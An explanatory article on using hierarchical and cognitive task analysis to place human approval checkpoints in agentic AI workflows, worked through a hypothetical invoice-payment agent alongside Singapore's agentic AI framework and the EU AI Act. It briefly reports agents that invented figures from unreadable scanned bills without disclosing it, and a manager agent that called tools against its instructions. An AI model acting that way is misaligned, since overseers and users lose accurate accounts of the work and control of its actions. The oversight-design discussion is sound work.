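# Using human factors task analysis to place oversight checkpoints in agentic AI workflows

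## Agent workflows, checkpoints and task analysis

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using software tools. Organisations that let agents change databases, send messages or move money usually want a person to review some of that work before it takes effect, and must decide which parts. Human factors engineering, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with machines. Since the 1950s its practitioners have used a group of methods called task analysis to break work into parts and find the parts most likely to go wrong. They devised these methods for human operators, but an analyst might also use them to work out where an agent should stop and wait for a person. That depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

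### Agents and workflows

There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a typical description, in which agents plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. Many current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model receives instructions, works out a series of steps and calls tools to carry them out. A tool is a function with a fixed interface, such as one that searches a database or submits a payment order. The agent reads the result of each call and uses it to choose the next step.

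The programmers of conventional software decide in advance how it will respond to each kind of input. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, point out that an agent reasons while it runs, so it can handle situations that nobody listed during design. It can also do harmful things that nobody listed, which is why people need to oversee it.

IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, which is how freely it can choose its own steps. An agent with access to the company bank account and a strict written procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy. According to IMDA, most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy.

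A workflow is the whole sequence of work that an agent and people do toward one overall goal. For example, a hypothetical agent pays supplier invoices for a mid-sized manufacturer. It reads each invoice that arrives by email, matches it to a purchase order and a delivery record, checks the supplier's bank details and submits the payment. The workflow also includes the work of the buyer who raised the purchase order and the warehouse clerk who recorded the delivery.

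### What happens at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until a person approves, changes or rejects what it has done or is about to do. Suppose the invoice agent has prepared a payment of $18,400. Software between the agent and the bank holds the payment and sends an accounts clerk a request showing the amount, the supplier and the purchase order. If the clerk approves the payment, the money goes out. If the clerk corrects the amount, the agent continues from the corrected version. If the clerk rejects the payment, the agent drops it or looks for the problem. A checkpoint therefore delays the work and takes up the clerk's attention.

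IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short, avoid long logs and raw data, and include useful information such as the action's risk or a confidence score. A yes or no is enough for access to a database. A person reviewing an agent's plan may do better to edit it, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require a written justification with the decision. If the reviewer is unavailable, IMDA advises refusing the action by default.

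Three other controls often go under the same name of "human oversight", and none of them makes the agent wait for a person's decision.

During monitoring, a person or program watches the agent as it runs and raises an alert when, for example, a tool call fails repeatedly or the agent tries to open a system it is not authorized to use. The agent keeps going unless somebody interrupts it, so an agent that acts quickly may do damage before anyone stops it.

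Auditing checks an agent's actions after it has taken them. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent close routine IT requests such as password resets without an engineer, while a reviewer checks a cross-section of the records every two weeks. This is reasonable for password resets because Dayos can undo them, but it would be much less reassuring if the agent could send a payment to a fraudster.

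Permission limits prevent an agent from taking certain actions in the first place. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs a payroll agent under such limits. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, so nobody has to judge each case. A $50,000 ceiling would stop the invoice agent from paying $2 million, but it would not stop it from sending $18,400 to the wrong supplier.

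Organisations can combine these controls, for example by having automated monitoring trigger a checkpoint. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a user can give standing approval to a type of command. If monitoring later flags a similar command as suspicious, the user has to approve it again.

### Placing checkpoints by type of action

The usual way to place checkpoints today is to list the action types that need approval. Singapore's framework, which is guidance and not law, is a developed example. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the MDDI announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In that first version, IMDA already advised organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit the human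 oversight itself. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and a further update on 5 June.

In the current version IMDA gives four triggers for a checkpoint:

- High-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in medicine or law, or doing anything that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
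- Atypical behaviour, as when an agent opens a database outside its work or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- User-defined boundaries, such as a rule that purchases above a certain sum need the user's approval.

Only the high-stakes and irreversible triggers are strictly lists of action types. An organisation needs some record of normal behaviour to spot atypical behaviour, and user-defined boundaries depend on what each user chooses. Payments are listed among the irreversible actions, so the invoice agent would stop before every payment unless the company decided otherwise.

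How often a person steps in also depends on the general arrangement between person and agent. IMDA distinguishes four levels of this arrangement, and the right-hand column applies them to the invoice agent.

| Level of human involvement | What the person does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each match and each payment |
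| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves every payment and takes over disputed invoices |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails | A clerk approves payments above $10,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the run, but may audit it later | An auditor samples last month's payments |

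CodeBuddy, for example, has a default list of which actions need the user's approval. The agent can read files freely, but it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lapses at the end of the session. It also needs approval to send requests over the network and to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The user can make approval for shell commands permanent for a project or a command. Such a list is useful because a program can enforce it, users can understand it, and a company can adopt it on the first day without studying the work.

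Its weakness is that an error may do harm far from where the agent made it. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a supplier's name and matches the invoice to the wrong record. Reading and matching change nothing in any system, so a list like CodeBuddy's would let both through. The clerk sees only the payment request, where the invoice and record appear to match. IMDA describes the same mechanism in supply chains, where one invented stock figure can lead an agent to order far too much or too little. The list also sends the clerk many sound payments to review, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

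Some organisations already go beyond a plain list. Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles 60% of tickets alone and diagnoses another 30%, for which an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos on the source of a private client's wealth, and a person checks the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents. The check follows a step where errors can enter, although that step changes nothing outside the system. The case study does not explain how the bank chose that checkpoint.

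In October, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents. A week later, Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) described a government starter kit for testing the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make.

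### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers (roughly, the companies that put AI systems on the market) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

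The overseers must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

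None of this sets a point at which an agent must wait for approval. The only passage that comes close covers remote biometric identification, recognising people from afar by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, good monitoring and a stop button might satisfy the wording without any checkpoint, though no court has yet ruled on that reading.

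Article 14 does not apply yet. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems on the market before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

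The article probably would not apply to the invoice agent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news report on the deal behind the new dates, gives examples of high-risk use that include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, but not paying invoices. However, much depends on how the vendor describes the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, human involvement does not affect classification, so a company cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a human reviewer. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

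### Where task analysis comes in

Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, traces task analysis to the 1950s, when automation was reducing the physical effort of industrial and military jobs and increasing the mental effort of monitoring and controlling complex machinery. Time-and-motion study, the standard method of describing work for half a century, records a worker's movements and how long they take. It suits bricklaying but would miss nearly all of the job of a control room operator, who may sit still for an hour and then make one decision that matters. A list of actions can also mislead because people doing complex work reach the same goal by different routes. In 1953 R. B. Miller published an alternative in which the analyst divides the work into subtasks and notes for each one what the operator sees, which control the operator uses and how, what feedback shows that the response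 was adequate, how accurate the response must be and how it typically goes wrong. Miller later distinguished describing a task from analysing it, which means looking for sources of error and proposing remedies. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which dates from the 1960s, analyses tasks by breaking down goals instead of listing activities.

A list of action types has some of the weakness of time-and-motion study, because it sorts an agent's work by outward form. Two payments fall under the same entry even if one follows a routine match and the other follows a guess about who sent the invoice. It is therefore natural to try the remedy that worked for control rooms, but the resemblance alone does not show that it will work for agents. That depends on four premises:

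1. An agent's work divides into meaningful subtasks.
2. Somebody can estimate the risk of each subtask.
3. A person can catch the errors at the points where the agent stops.
4. Checkpoints placed in this way do better than a list of action types.

Dividing the work is easy when the agent follows a written procedure, as IMDA recommends for process-driven tasks. It is harder when the agent chooses its own steps, because it may follow different sequences for two similar invoices. A task analyst would say that the goals stay the same even when the steps vary, since the agent always has to establish that the goods arrived before it pays for them. This seems right for invoices, but it is much less certain for open-ended work such as research, where the agent may revise its subgoals as it goes.

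Task analysis needs finer risk estimates than organisations usually make. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and severity, but its factors, such as reversibility and task complexity, are meant for judging a whole use case. Task analysis requires the probability that a particular subtask, such as checking a supplier's bank details, will fail, and the cost if it does. The cost is often fairly easy to quantify. The probability is harder, and Annett concedes that even for human work analysts often lack the data and have to estimate.

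A well-placed checkpoint doesn't help if the reviewer approves everything, and reviewers often miss errors. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It could just as well mean that the agent is rarely wrong, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

The premise that the analysis outperforms a list is the hardest to meet, because the other three could all be true and this one still false. A list is quick to write, whereas HTA, by Annett's own account, takes time and skill. The analysis has to prevent a larger number of serious errors than the list for the same hours of review, or as many for fewer hours, and the gain has to be large enough to justify the extra work. It would fail if the subtasks it singled out were mostly the payments and deletions that any sensible list already contains. The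 list used for comparison should also be a good one, closer to Dayos's scored tiers than to a bare rule about payments.

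## Breaking an agent's work into goals, operations and plans

To place checkpoints better than a list of action types allows, an analyst needs a description of the work that stays valid from one invoice to the next. In HTA, this description is a tree. The analyst puts the overall goal at the top, divides it into smaller goals, and divides some of those again. A checkpoint is only one remedy for the weaknesses this analysis reveals, and a clearer instruction or a tighter permission limit may sometimes work better.

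### Goals and operations

Annett defines a goal as a specific state of affairs, such as an event or a measurable value. "The supplier has received the right amount" fits this definition because it describes a state that somebody can check, whereas "submit the payment" names an action. A goal can be divided by separating the criteria it contains or by listing the subgoals that lead to it. The criteria for paying an invoice correctly are paying the right supplier, the right amount, once, and on time. For the invoice agent, goal 0 is to pay valid invoices correctly, and an illustrative first division splits it into six operations.

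| No. | Operation | State that shows success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice | The agent's record agrees with the document |
| 2 | Match it to order and delivery | The agent has the right order and delivery record and has found every difference |
| 3 | Resolve a mismatch | The buyer or supplier has explained the difference, and the company owes the amount on record |
| 4 | Change the supplier's bank details | The account on file belongs to the supplier |
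| 5 | Release payment | The right amount has reached that account, once |
| 6 | Record and notify | The ledger shows the payment and the supplier knows about it |

An operation is the basic unit of HTA. Besides its goal, it has an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows whether the goal has been met. The idea comes from a theory of behaviour that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published in 1960. In their example, a person driving in a nail looks to see if it is flush with the wood, hits it if it isn't, looks again, and stops once it is. Operation 4 might look like this when written out in full:

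- Goal: the account on file belongs to the supplier.
- Input: the account number on an invoice differs from the one on file.
- Action: call the supplier on a phone number already on file, ask about the change, and update the record if the supplier confirms it.
- Feedback: the supplier's confirmation over the phone, and a record that agrees with it.

Feedback is the part most likely to go wrong here. A supplier database will accept any well-formed account number, so an agent that relies on a "record updated" message will count the operation as a success even if a fraudster sent the invoice. Annett thinks people commonly underestimate feedback problems, perhaps because they describe tasks as "do x" when they should write "achieve state x". Delay makes such problems worse. The company may not learn that it paid the wrong account until the real supplier complains weeks later.

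Annett notes that an operation can belong to a person or a machine, so one tree can cover both. Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a consultancy's guide to analysing work shared by people and AI, starts from a three-step control task in which an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, then a supervisor approves the change. Adding an AI system brings the task to seven steps, and people still do four of them: the operator reviews the system's recommendation, confirms or overrides it, and monitors the result, and the supervisor reviews the log and approves. Operation 5 would also gain steps if a clerk had to approve the payment. The clerk's review would itself be an operation, with its own input, feedback and ways of failing.

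The operations under a goal shouldn't overlap, and together they should cover it completely. The six above don't quite cover goal 0, because paying correctly includes paying only once, and none of them has the agent look for an earlier payment of the same invoice. An analyst would probably add that search to operation 2.

### Plans

A plan is the rule for when and in what order the operations happen. The simplest is a fixed sequence, which Annett and colleagues write as 1 > 2. A decision, written 1 / 2, selects an operation according to a rule such as "if x is the case, do this". In a time-sharing plan, written 1 + 2, both operations must happen at the same time. A colon, as in 1 : 2, marks operations whose timing and order are not critical.

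The plan for goal 0 is mostly a sequence, with two conditions: do 1 and 2, do 3 if there is a mismatch, do 4 if the bank details have changed, then do 5 and 6. On a routine invoice, the goals of operations 3 and 4 stay latent, Annett's term for goals whose triggering conditions have not arisen. The tree still includes the operation for changing a bank account, even though someone who watched the agent process a hundred routine invoices might never see it happen.

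Writing out the plan helps the analyst notice missing parts. To follow "Do 4 if the bank details have changed", the agent must first compare the details with those on file, and that operation is not in the table either. If the agent skips the comparison, it will never start operation 4 and may pay into whatever account the invoice shows. The plan also needs a rule for stopping when an invoice turns out to be invalid, such as "if nobody can resolve the mismatch, stop without paying".

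Annett links the types of plan to typical human errors. People forget steps in long or rarely practised sequences. When they choose by rule, they may pick the wrong rule or apply the right one to the wrong object. Doing two things at once can distract or overload them. It's unclear how well this applies to agents, which may not get distracted the way people do. But an agent can apply the right rule to the wrong object, for example by carefully checking an invoice against another supplier's order.

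### How far to divide the work

An analyst could keep dividing operations forever. Annett's most general advice is to stop once the analyst has the information the analysis needs. Annett and Duncan published a more specific rule in 1967, the p × c criterion. Under this rule, the analyst stops dividing an operation once the probability that it fails (p) multiplied by the cost of failure (c) is acceptably low.

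The product of the two numbers matters more than either number alone. The invoice agent might fail to notify a supplier fairly often, but somebody can fix that with an email, so operation 6 can probably stay whole. Changes to bank details may rarely go wrong, but a single failure could send a large payment to a criminal. The analyst would therefore divide operation 4 into finding a trusted contact (4.1), getting confirmation (4.2) and updating the record (4.3).

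A tree made this way is deep in some places and shallow in others. In a worked example from HPOG, a human performance group for the oil and gas industry, the analysts divide the job of connecting a hose to a pump into four steps, ending with a pull to check that the fitting has locked. They leave seven other tasks whole because they are simple and physical or because procedures and training cover them. Annett contrasts this approach with that of large organisations, such as the military, that use a fixed number of levels and give too much detail on some parts of a task and too little on others.

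The reason for going after the largest sources of error first comes from Alphonse Chapanis, who wrote about errors in human-machine systems in 1951. Chapanis measured the error of a whole system by its variance, the average squared deviation from the intended output. If the errors of the components are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

Because the standard deviations of independent errors are squared before they are added, a large component dominates the total. Suppose three independent sources of error affect the amount the invoice agent pays, with standard deviations of $100, $30 and $20. The standard deviation of the total error is √(10,000 + 900 + 400), or about $106. Halving the largest source would reduce it to about $62, while eliminating both smaller sources would reduce it only to $100.

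The condition that errors are uncorrelated probably doesn't hold for an agent. If the agent misreads an order number in operation 1, it will probably also fetch the wrong order in operation 2. Fixing the first error also removes the second, which strengthens the case for fixing it. The problem is harder to fix if the language model has the same weakness in several operations. A model that confuses two similar supplier names may do so once when reading and again when matching, and dividing the work into smaller parts won't make those errors independent.

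Many payment failures are also all or nothing, such as sending money to the wrong supplier. Variance is a poor measure of these failures, and expected cost, p × c, is a better one. Expected costs are added without being squared, so starting with the largest is still sensible, but it has less of an advantage than in Chapanis's formula.

### The seven steps

Annett sets out the whole procedure in seven steps. For the invoice agent they would go roughly as follows.

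1. Decide what the analysis is for. If the company wants to place checkpoints, it needs less detail than it would for a training course for new clerks.
2. Agree on the goals with the people involved, and on what evidence would show success. The buyer may want suppliers paid quickly, while the auditor wants no payment without a delivery record. The analyst can help them settle this but shouldn't impose an answer.
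3. Choose sources of information, such as procedures, error records, observation and interviews. Observation alone can miss rare events that matter a great deal.
4. Collect the information and draft the tree, including what might happen as well as what should happen, with estimates of p and c.
5. Take the draft back to the same people and revise it until they accept it. At this stage they sometimes realise that events do not always follow the standard course.
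6. Pick out the operations that fail the p × c criterion, and any with special features such as a complicated plan or a need for specialist knowledge.
7. Form hypotheses about why those operations might fail, propose remedies and, if possible, test them.

Annett stresses that HTA contains no list of diagnoses or remedies. An analyst might use it to single out operation 4, but would still have to decide whether to put a checkpoint there or remove the agent's permission to edit bank details. Removing the permission could well be better, and an analyst who set out only to place checkpoints might overlook it.

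### Agents that vary their route

All this assumes that the agent's work divides into meaningful subtasks. If an agent takes a different route on every run, the tree may describe a task that the agent doesn't perform.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much the route varies. Six models from 2024 and 2025 did each of 19 office tasks ten times, such as finding a contact, scheduling a meeting or valuing an inventory. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the tool calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided this by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if the invoice agent calls four tools on Monday and the same four plus a web search on Tuesday, the score is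 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

The average score was 0.87, so the models mostly used the same tools in the same order. They were less consistent in the arguments (the values they passed to the tools), which had an average overlap of 0.69. Vague requests lowered both scores. Runs were also correct more often when tool order was more consistent, at 90.2% for combinations of model and task that scored 0.90 or more on order, compared with 61.2% for the rest.

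Variation in the tool-call arguments was not associated with failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. Applying that conclusion to payments would be dangerous, because the arguments in operation 5 are the amount and the account number. Many of the differences in the experiment were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. The tasks were also short, averaging about two or three tool calls, and agents have more room to diverge in longer work.

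Some variation goes against the developer's instructions. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a small calculator system 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. The system had an agent that splits up expressions, an agent that calculates, and a manager that was instructed only to delegate. In most runs the manager called the arithmetic tools itself. In some rarer runs the language model added parentheses to the sum, and the calculating agent called a tool to evaluate them.

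Fournier and colleagues used process mining, which reconstructs a flow chart from time-stamped logs. They then sorted the chart's branches into decision points, which follow a rule the developer wrote, and variation points, which result from the model's unpredictability. A decision point belongs in an HTA plan, while a variation point means that the plan is incomplete or the agent is not following it. For the manager agent that did not follow its instructions, the fix was one line of code that explicitly gave it no tools.

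Logs are much less helpful for finding rare routes. If an agent takes a branch in a fraction q of its runs, the analyst needs enough runs n that (1 − q)ⁿ is below 0.05 to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. A branch that occurs in 1% of runs requires 299 runs, and one that occurs in 0.1% requires almost 3,000. A company that pays thousands of invoices a month would soon meet branches that testing had missed. This is a good reason to ask what might happen, as in Annett's fourth step, as well as checking the logs.

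Analysing goals instead of actions makes much of the variation in the agent's actions irrelevant. An extra web search doesn't affect whether the agent has found the right delivery record. If the agent skips the delivery record, the analyst can see that it has missed a subgoal, whatever route it took. But the plan then sets a standard for the agent instead of describing what it does, so the company has to enforce the plan in software or check the state at the end of each operation. None of this evidence supports the premise for open-ended work.

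The tree may also remain usable when the model is replaced. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 recorded runs from 21 benchmarks and found stable patterns of behaviour that come from the underlying model, even after controlling for the task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A company that replaces the model in its invoice agent could probably keep the existing goals and plans, but it would have to re-estimate how likely each operation is to fail.

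### Workflows derived from recordings

There is also evidence that agents and people share the same subgoals. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded both doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers did each task, giving 48 human recordings. The 64 agent recordings came from ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two models.

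Each recording is a series of actions and screenshots. Recordings of people averaged 981 actions, even after cleaning, and recordings of agents averaged 34. The researchers' software first cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose and labelled each one with a goal. Finally, it summarised groups of goals into higher-level goals until it reached the task as a whole. This works from the bottom up, whereas an HTA analyst starts from what the organisation wants.

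At the top level, human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and 99.8% of the shared steps were in the same order. People who worked without AI shared about as many steps with each other (84.0%). One level down, agents matched only 34.9% of the steps of people who used programs and 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't, because the agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos. Workers agreed on the goals but differed in the actions, roughly as Annett's account would lead one to expect.

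The 83.0% figure is less impressive than it looks, though, because almost any two workers will appear similar if their work is described coarsely enough, as in "clean the data, then make the slides". In addition, a language model wrote the goals and made the first attempt at matching them, although the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

A more serious problem with building an HTA from an agent's logs is that the derived steps can hide invented data. In one task, very close to operation 1, agents had to extract figures from scanned bills. An agent that couldn't read the bills invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases the derived steps often just restated the user's instruction, so the workflow contained a step for extracting data from five receipts when the agent had made up five entries. Newer agents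 may well read scans better, but when one does fail like this, a label based on its own account of the work will not reveal it. The feedback for operation 1 therefore has to come from comparing the extracted figures with the document.

### Procedures and work-as-done

Written procedures are the other obvious source for a tree, and they can be misleading about people in much the same way. Ergonomists distinguish work-as-done, what people actually do, from work-as-imagined, an idealised account of what they should do.

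In *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses give drugs by infusion in a 20-bed intensive care unit in England. Clinicians from the unit met safety and human factors specialists about once a month between September 2018 and May 2019. The group used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps what a system does and how variation in one function affects the others, to produce a map of 38 functions.

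Ideally, a doctor writes a full prescription, a nurse prepares the drug, and a second nurse checks everything before the infusion starts. In practice, a doctor might give a spoken order in an emergency and write it down later. If an infusion was running out and no doctor was available, the nurse might continue it, expecting an order to follow. The second nurse's check was sometimes a quick confirmation, sometimes came after the infusion had started, and sometimes didn't happen.

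Furniss and colleagues chose not to call any of this error. The rules conflicted, since nurses were not supposed to leave their own patients but had to leave them to check a colleague's infusion. The study covers a single unit, and the clinicians on the research team were describing their own workplace, so it is better evidence that these departures occur than of how often.

An analyst may have trouble finding out about such practices. In the guide from Human Reliability Associates, Furniss recalled that the researchers had thought of a system that would let a nurse record an unprescribed drug and alert a doctor at once. The nurses said that nobody could build this in, because managers who learned of the practice would "double down and exclude it". If the analyst agrees the goals in step 2 only with managers, the tree will probably describe work-as-imagined.

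Something similar could easily happen with invoices. Suppose the warehouse is slow to record Friday deliveries, and the clerks routinely pay a few trusted suppliers without waiting for the records. An agent that follows the written procedure will treat each of these invoices as a mismatch, so operation 3 will run much more often than planned. If developers instead build the agent from payment logs, it may learn to ignore missing delivery records and pay for goods that never arrived. Interviewing the clerks is the best way to find out which suppliers they trust and why.

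The agent will also change the clerks' work. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people who handed whole tasks to AI tools shared only 40.3% of their steps with people who worked without AI, because the AI users spent much of their time reviewing and debugging. An analysis of the clerks' old job would therefore be a poor guide to their new one, and the analyst should revisit it once the agent is running.

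### How well people do HTA

The quality of the tree also depends on who draws it. Annett describes an experiment from 2000 in which Patrick, Gregov and Halliday taught a small group of students the main features of HTA, including the p × c criterion, and asked them to analyse making a cup of tea or painting a door. The students did poorly, especially at building a hierarchy. Better training helped in a second experiment but did not solve all the problems.

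Experience does not fully solve the problem either. Adams, Fisk and Rogers (2017), in *Skill components of task analysis*, gave the same cooking and communication tasks to 36 novices and eight experienced analysts. After training, the novices improved on some criteria but remained well below full marks on others. The experienced analysts produced trees only two or three levels deep and also scored low on some criteria. They may have been careless, or textbook criteria may be a poor measure of a useful analysis. The purpose of an HTA is supposed to determine its depth, and the study gave them no real problem to solve.

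Practice in industry is uneven too. In 1998, Ainsworth and Marshall surveyed 30 task analysis studies from the defence industry. According to Annett's account, only half of the studies specified a stop rule, and only a minority reported their recommendations and how the analysts had arrived at them. The most insightful analyses came from the people with the most human factors experience, so a software developer working from a template would probably produce a less insightful one.

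HTA also takes time. Annett reports that Stanton and Stevenage gave nine engineering students up to four hours of training in 11 methods, then asked them to evaluate a car radio with each. HTA took the longest, and the students preferred observation and interviews. This study was small and covered only one device, but a larger survey of professional ergonomists, with a low response rate, likewise found a consensus that HTA is useful but needs more training and practice than most methods.

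A larger gap is the shortage of evidence that HTA gives valid results. Annett calls the empirical test in step 7 the ultimate test of validity but says that such tests are "rarely, if ever, reported". Annett's best evidence is that people have used HTA in many fields for over 30 years. That is some evidence, since safety-critical industries have had reason to drop methods that waste their time, but plenty of professions have kept up practices that didn't work. The studies of students and practitioners mainly scored the form of the tree, so it is also unclear whether two analysts would single out the same risky operations, which matters far more for placing checkpoints.

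### Letting a language model write the tree

A language model could draft a tree much faster than an analyst, which would greatly weaken the objection about cost. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, divides a task into subtasks following HTA and decides whether to do each one itself or ask the user. It asks when a subtask needs a human ability such as creative judgement, when the user has relevant private information or preferences, or when the user has to take responsibility for a decision.

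Tang and colleagues tested the system with 32 people, half planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each person had one session with the system and one with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model and tools. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with the system and 72.7% with the assistant. For stories, an automated score was 68.4 with the system and 58.6 with the assistant, and human raters also preferred the outlines made with the system. Writers reported less mental effort with the system, but the difference for travel planners was not statistically significant.

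These results are encouraging evidence that an agent should ask for help at selected points, but much weaker evidence that the model is good at HTA, because the researchers compared the finished plans and stories and did not score the trees. The benefit may have come simply from asking people about their preferences. Some participants also felt "carried along" by the system, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding light checkpoints to give users more control.

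The system also differs from HTA in when it stops dividing a task. It stops once the model or the user can carry out each part, whereas an analyst using the p × c criterion continues until failure is tolerable. "Change the supplier's bank details" is easy to carry out in one step, so a model following the system's rule might not divide it, even though it is probably the operation that most needs dividing. A developer could instruct the model to apply the p × c criterion instead, but the model may then have to invent the estimates of probability and cost.

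A tree that a model produces from the written procedure would also leave out the Friday deliveries. Until someone compares model-produced trees with those of trained analysts, a company should treat one as a first draft for step 5, when the clerks and warehouse staff can point out its errors.

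## Finding the decisions that need human judgement

The clerks could tell an analyst a great deal about Friday deliveries and trusted suppliers, but the analyst has to know how to ask, and HTA is little help with this. For operation 3, "resolve a mismatch", the invoice agent's tree gives a state that shows success and a rule for when to start. A clerk who resolves mismatches every day also relies on cues (details that hint at what is going on), knowledge of how particular suppliers behave, and a sense of when paying quickly is worth a small risk. The tree omits all of this, although it may be most of what separates a good clerk from a poor one.

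Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods. *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (Militello and Hutton, 1998) defines CTA by its purpose, which is to identify the mental skills people need to do a task well. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) dates the term to the 1970s.

*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) gives an example of what analysts learn from such interviews. A weather forecaster had to predict when fog would clear enough for aircraft to leave. She looked toward the city centre and counted how many storeys she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected no departures before the afternoon. Hoffman thinks the rule was very valuable but that no organisation would put it in a formal procedure.

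### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method (CDM) in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that expertise often shows only at the edges of a field, because any trained person can handle the routine cases. The interviewer therefore asks about one difficult incident and spends up to two hours on it, going over the same events several times. With an accounts clerk, and an invented incident, the interview might go like this:

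1. **Choosing the incident.** The clerk recalls a morning when a packaging supplier pressed for payment of an invoice that had no delivery record.
2. **The account.** The clerk tells the story from beginning to end. The supplier sent three messages before noon. The clerk held the payment and called the number on file, and the supplier's bookkeeper knew nothing about the invoice.
3. **The timeline.** Interviewer and clerk put the events in order and correct them together. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to the older method that the CDM extends, recommends including what the person thought and perceived as well as what happened.
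4. **Deepening.** The interviewer goes through the timeline and questions each judgement. In Hoffman's shortened version the questions include "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" and "How did this case relate to typical cases you have encountered?" Roe (2024), in *Local rationality questions*, a list of questions for finding out why a decision made sense at the time, adds one about whether the person weighed several options or saw a standard situation. The clerk answers that the amount was ordinary, but this bookkeeper never chases a payment before the end of the month.
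5. **What if.** Global Cognition suggests ending with hypothetical questions. What if the same messages had come from a supplier known to be short of cash? The clerk would have asked the buyer about the delivery and probably paid.

The last answer matters most for the agent because it shows that the clerk's cue is urgency from a supplier that is normally patient. Without it, an analyst might record the cue as "urgent messages are suspicious", and the agent would delay every supplier with a cash problem.

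Klein and MacGregor list three products of the method: an inventory of the critical cues, a diagram of how the person's understanding of the situation developed, and a classification of the decision strategies. Producing them takes a lot of work. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, spent about 30 hours analysing a single medical procedure. The interviews also require practice. Militello found that newcomers struggle to get the expert to describe a suitable incident, and that some ask detailed questions before they have a timeline and end up with a jumbled story.

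### Applied Cognitive Task Analysis

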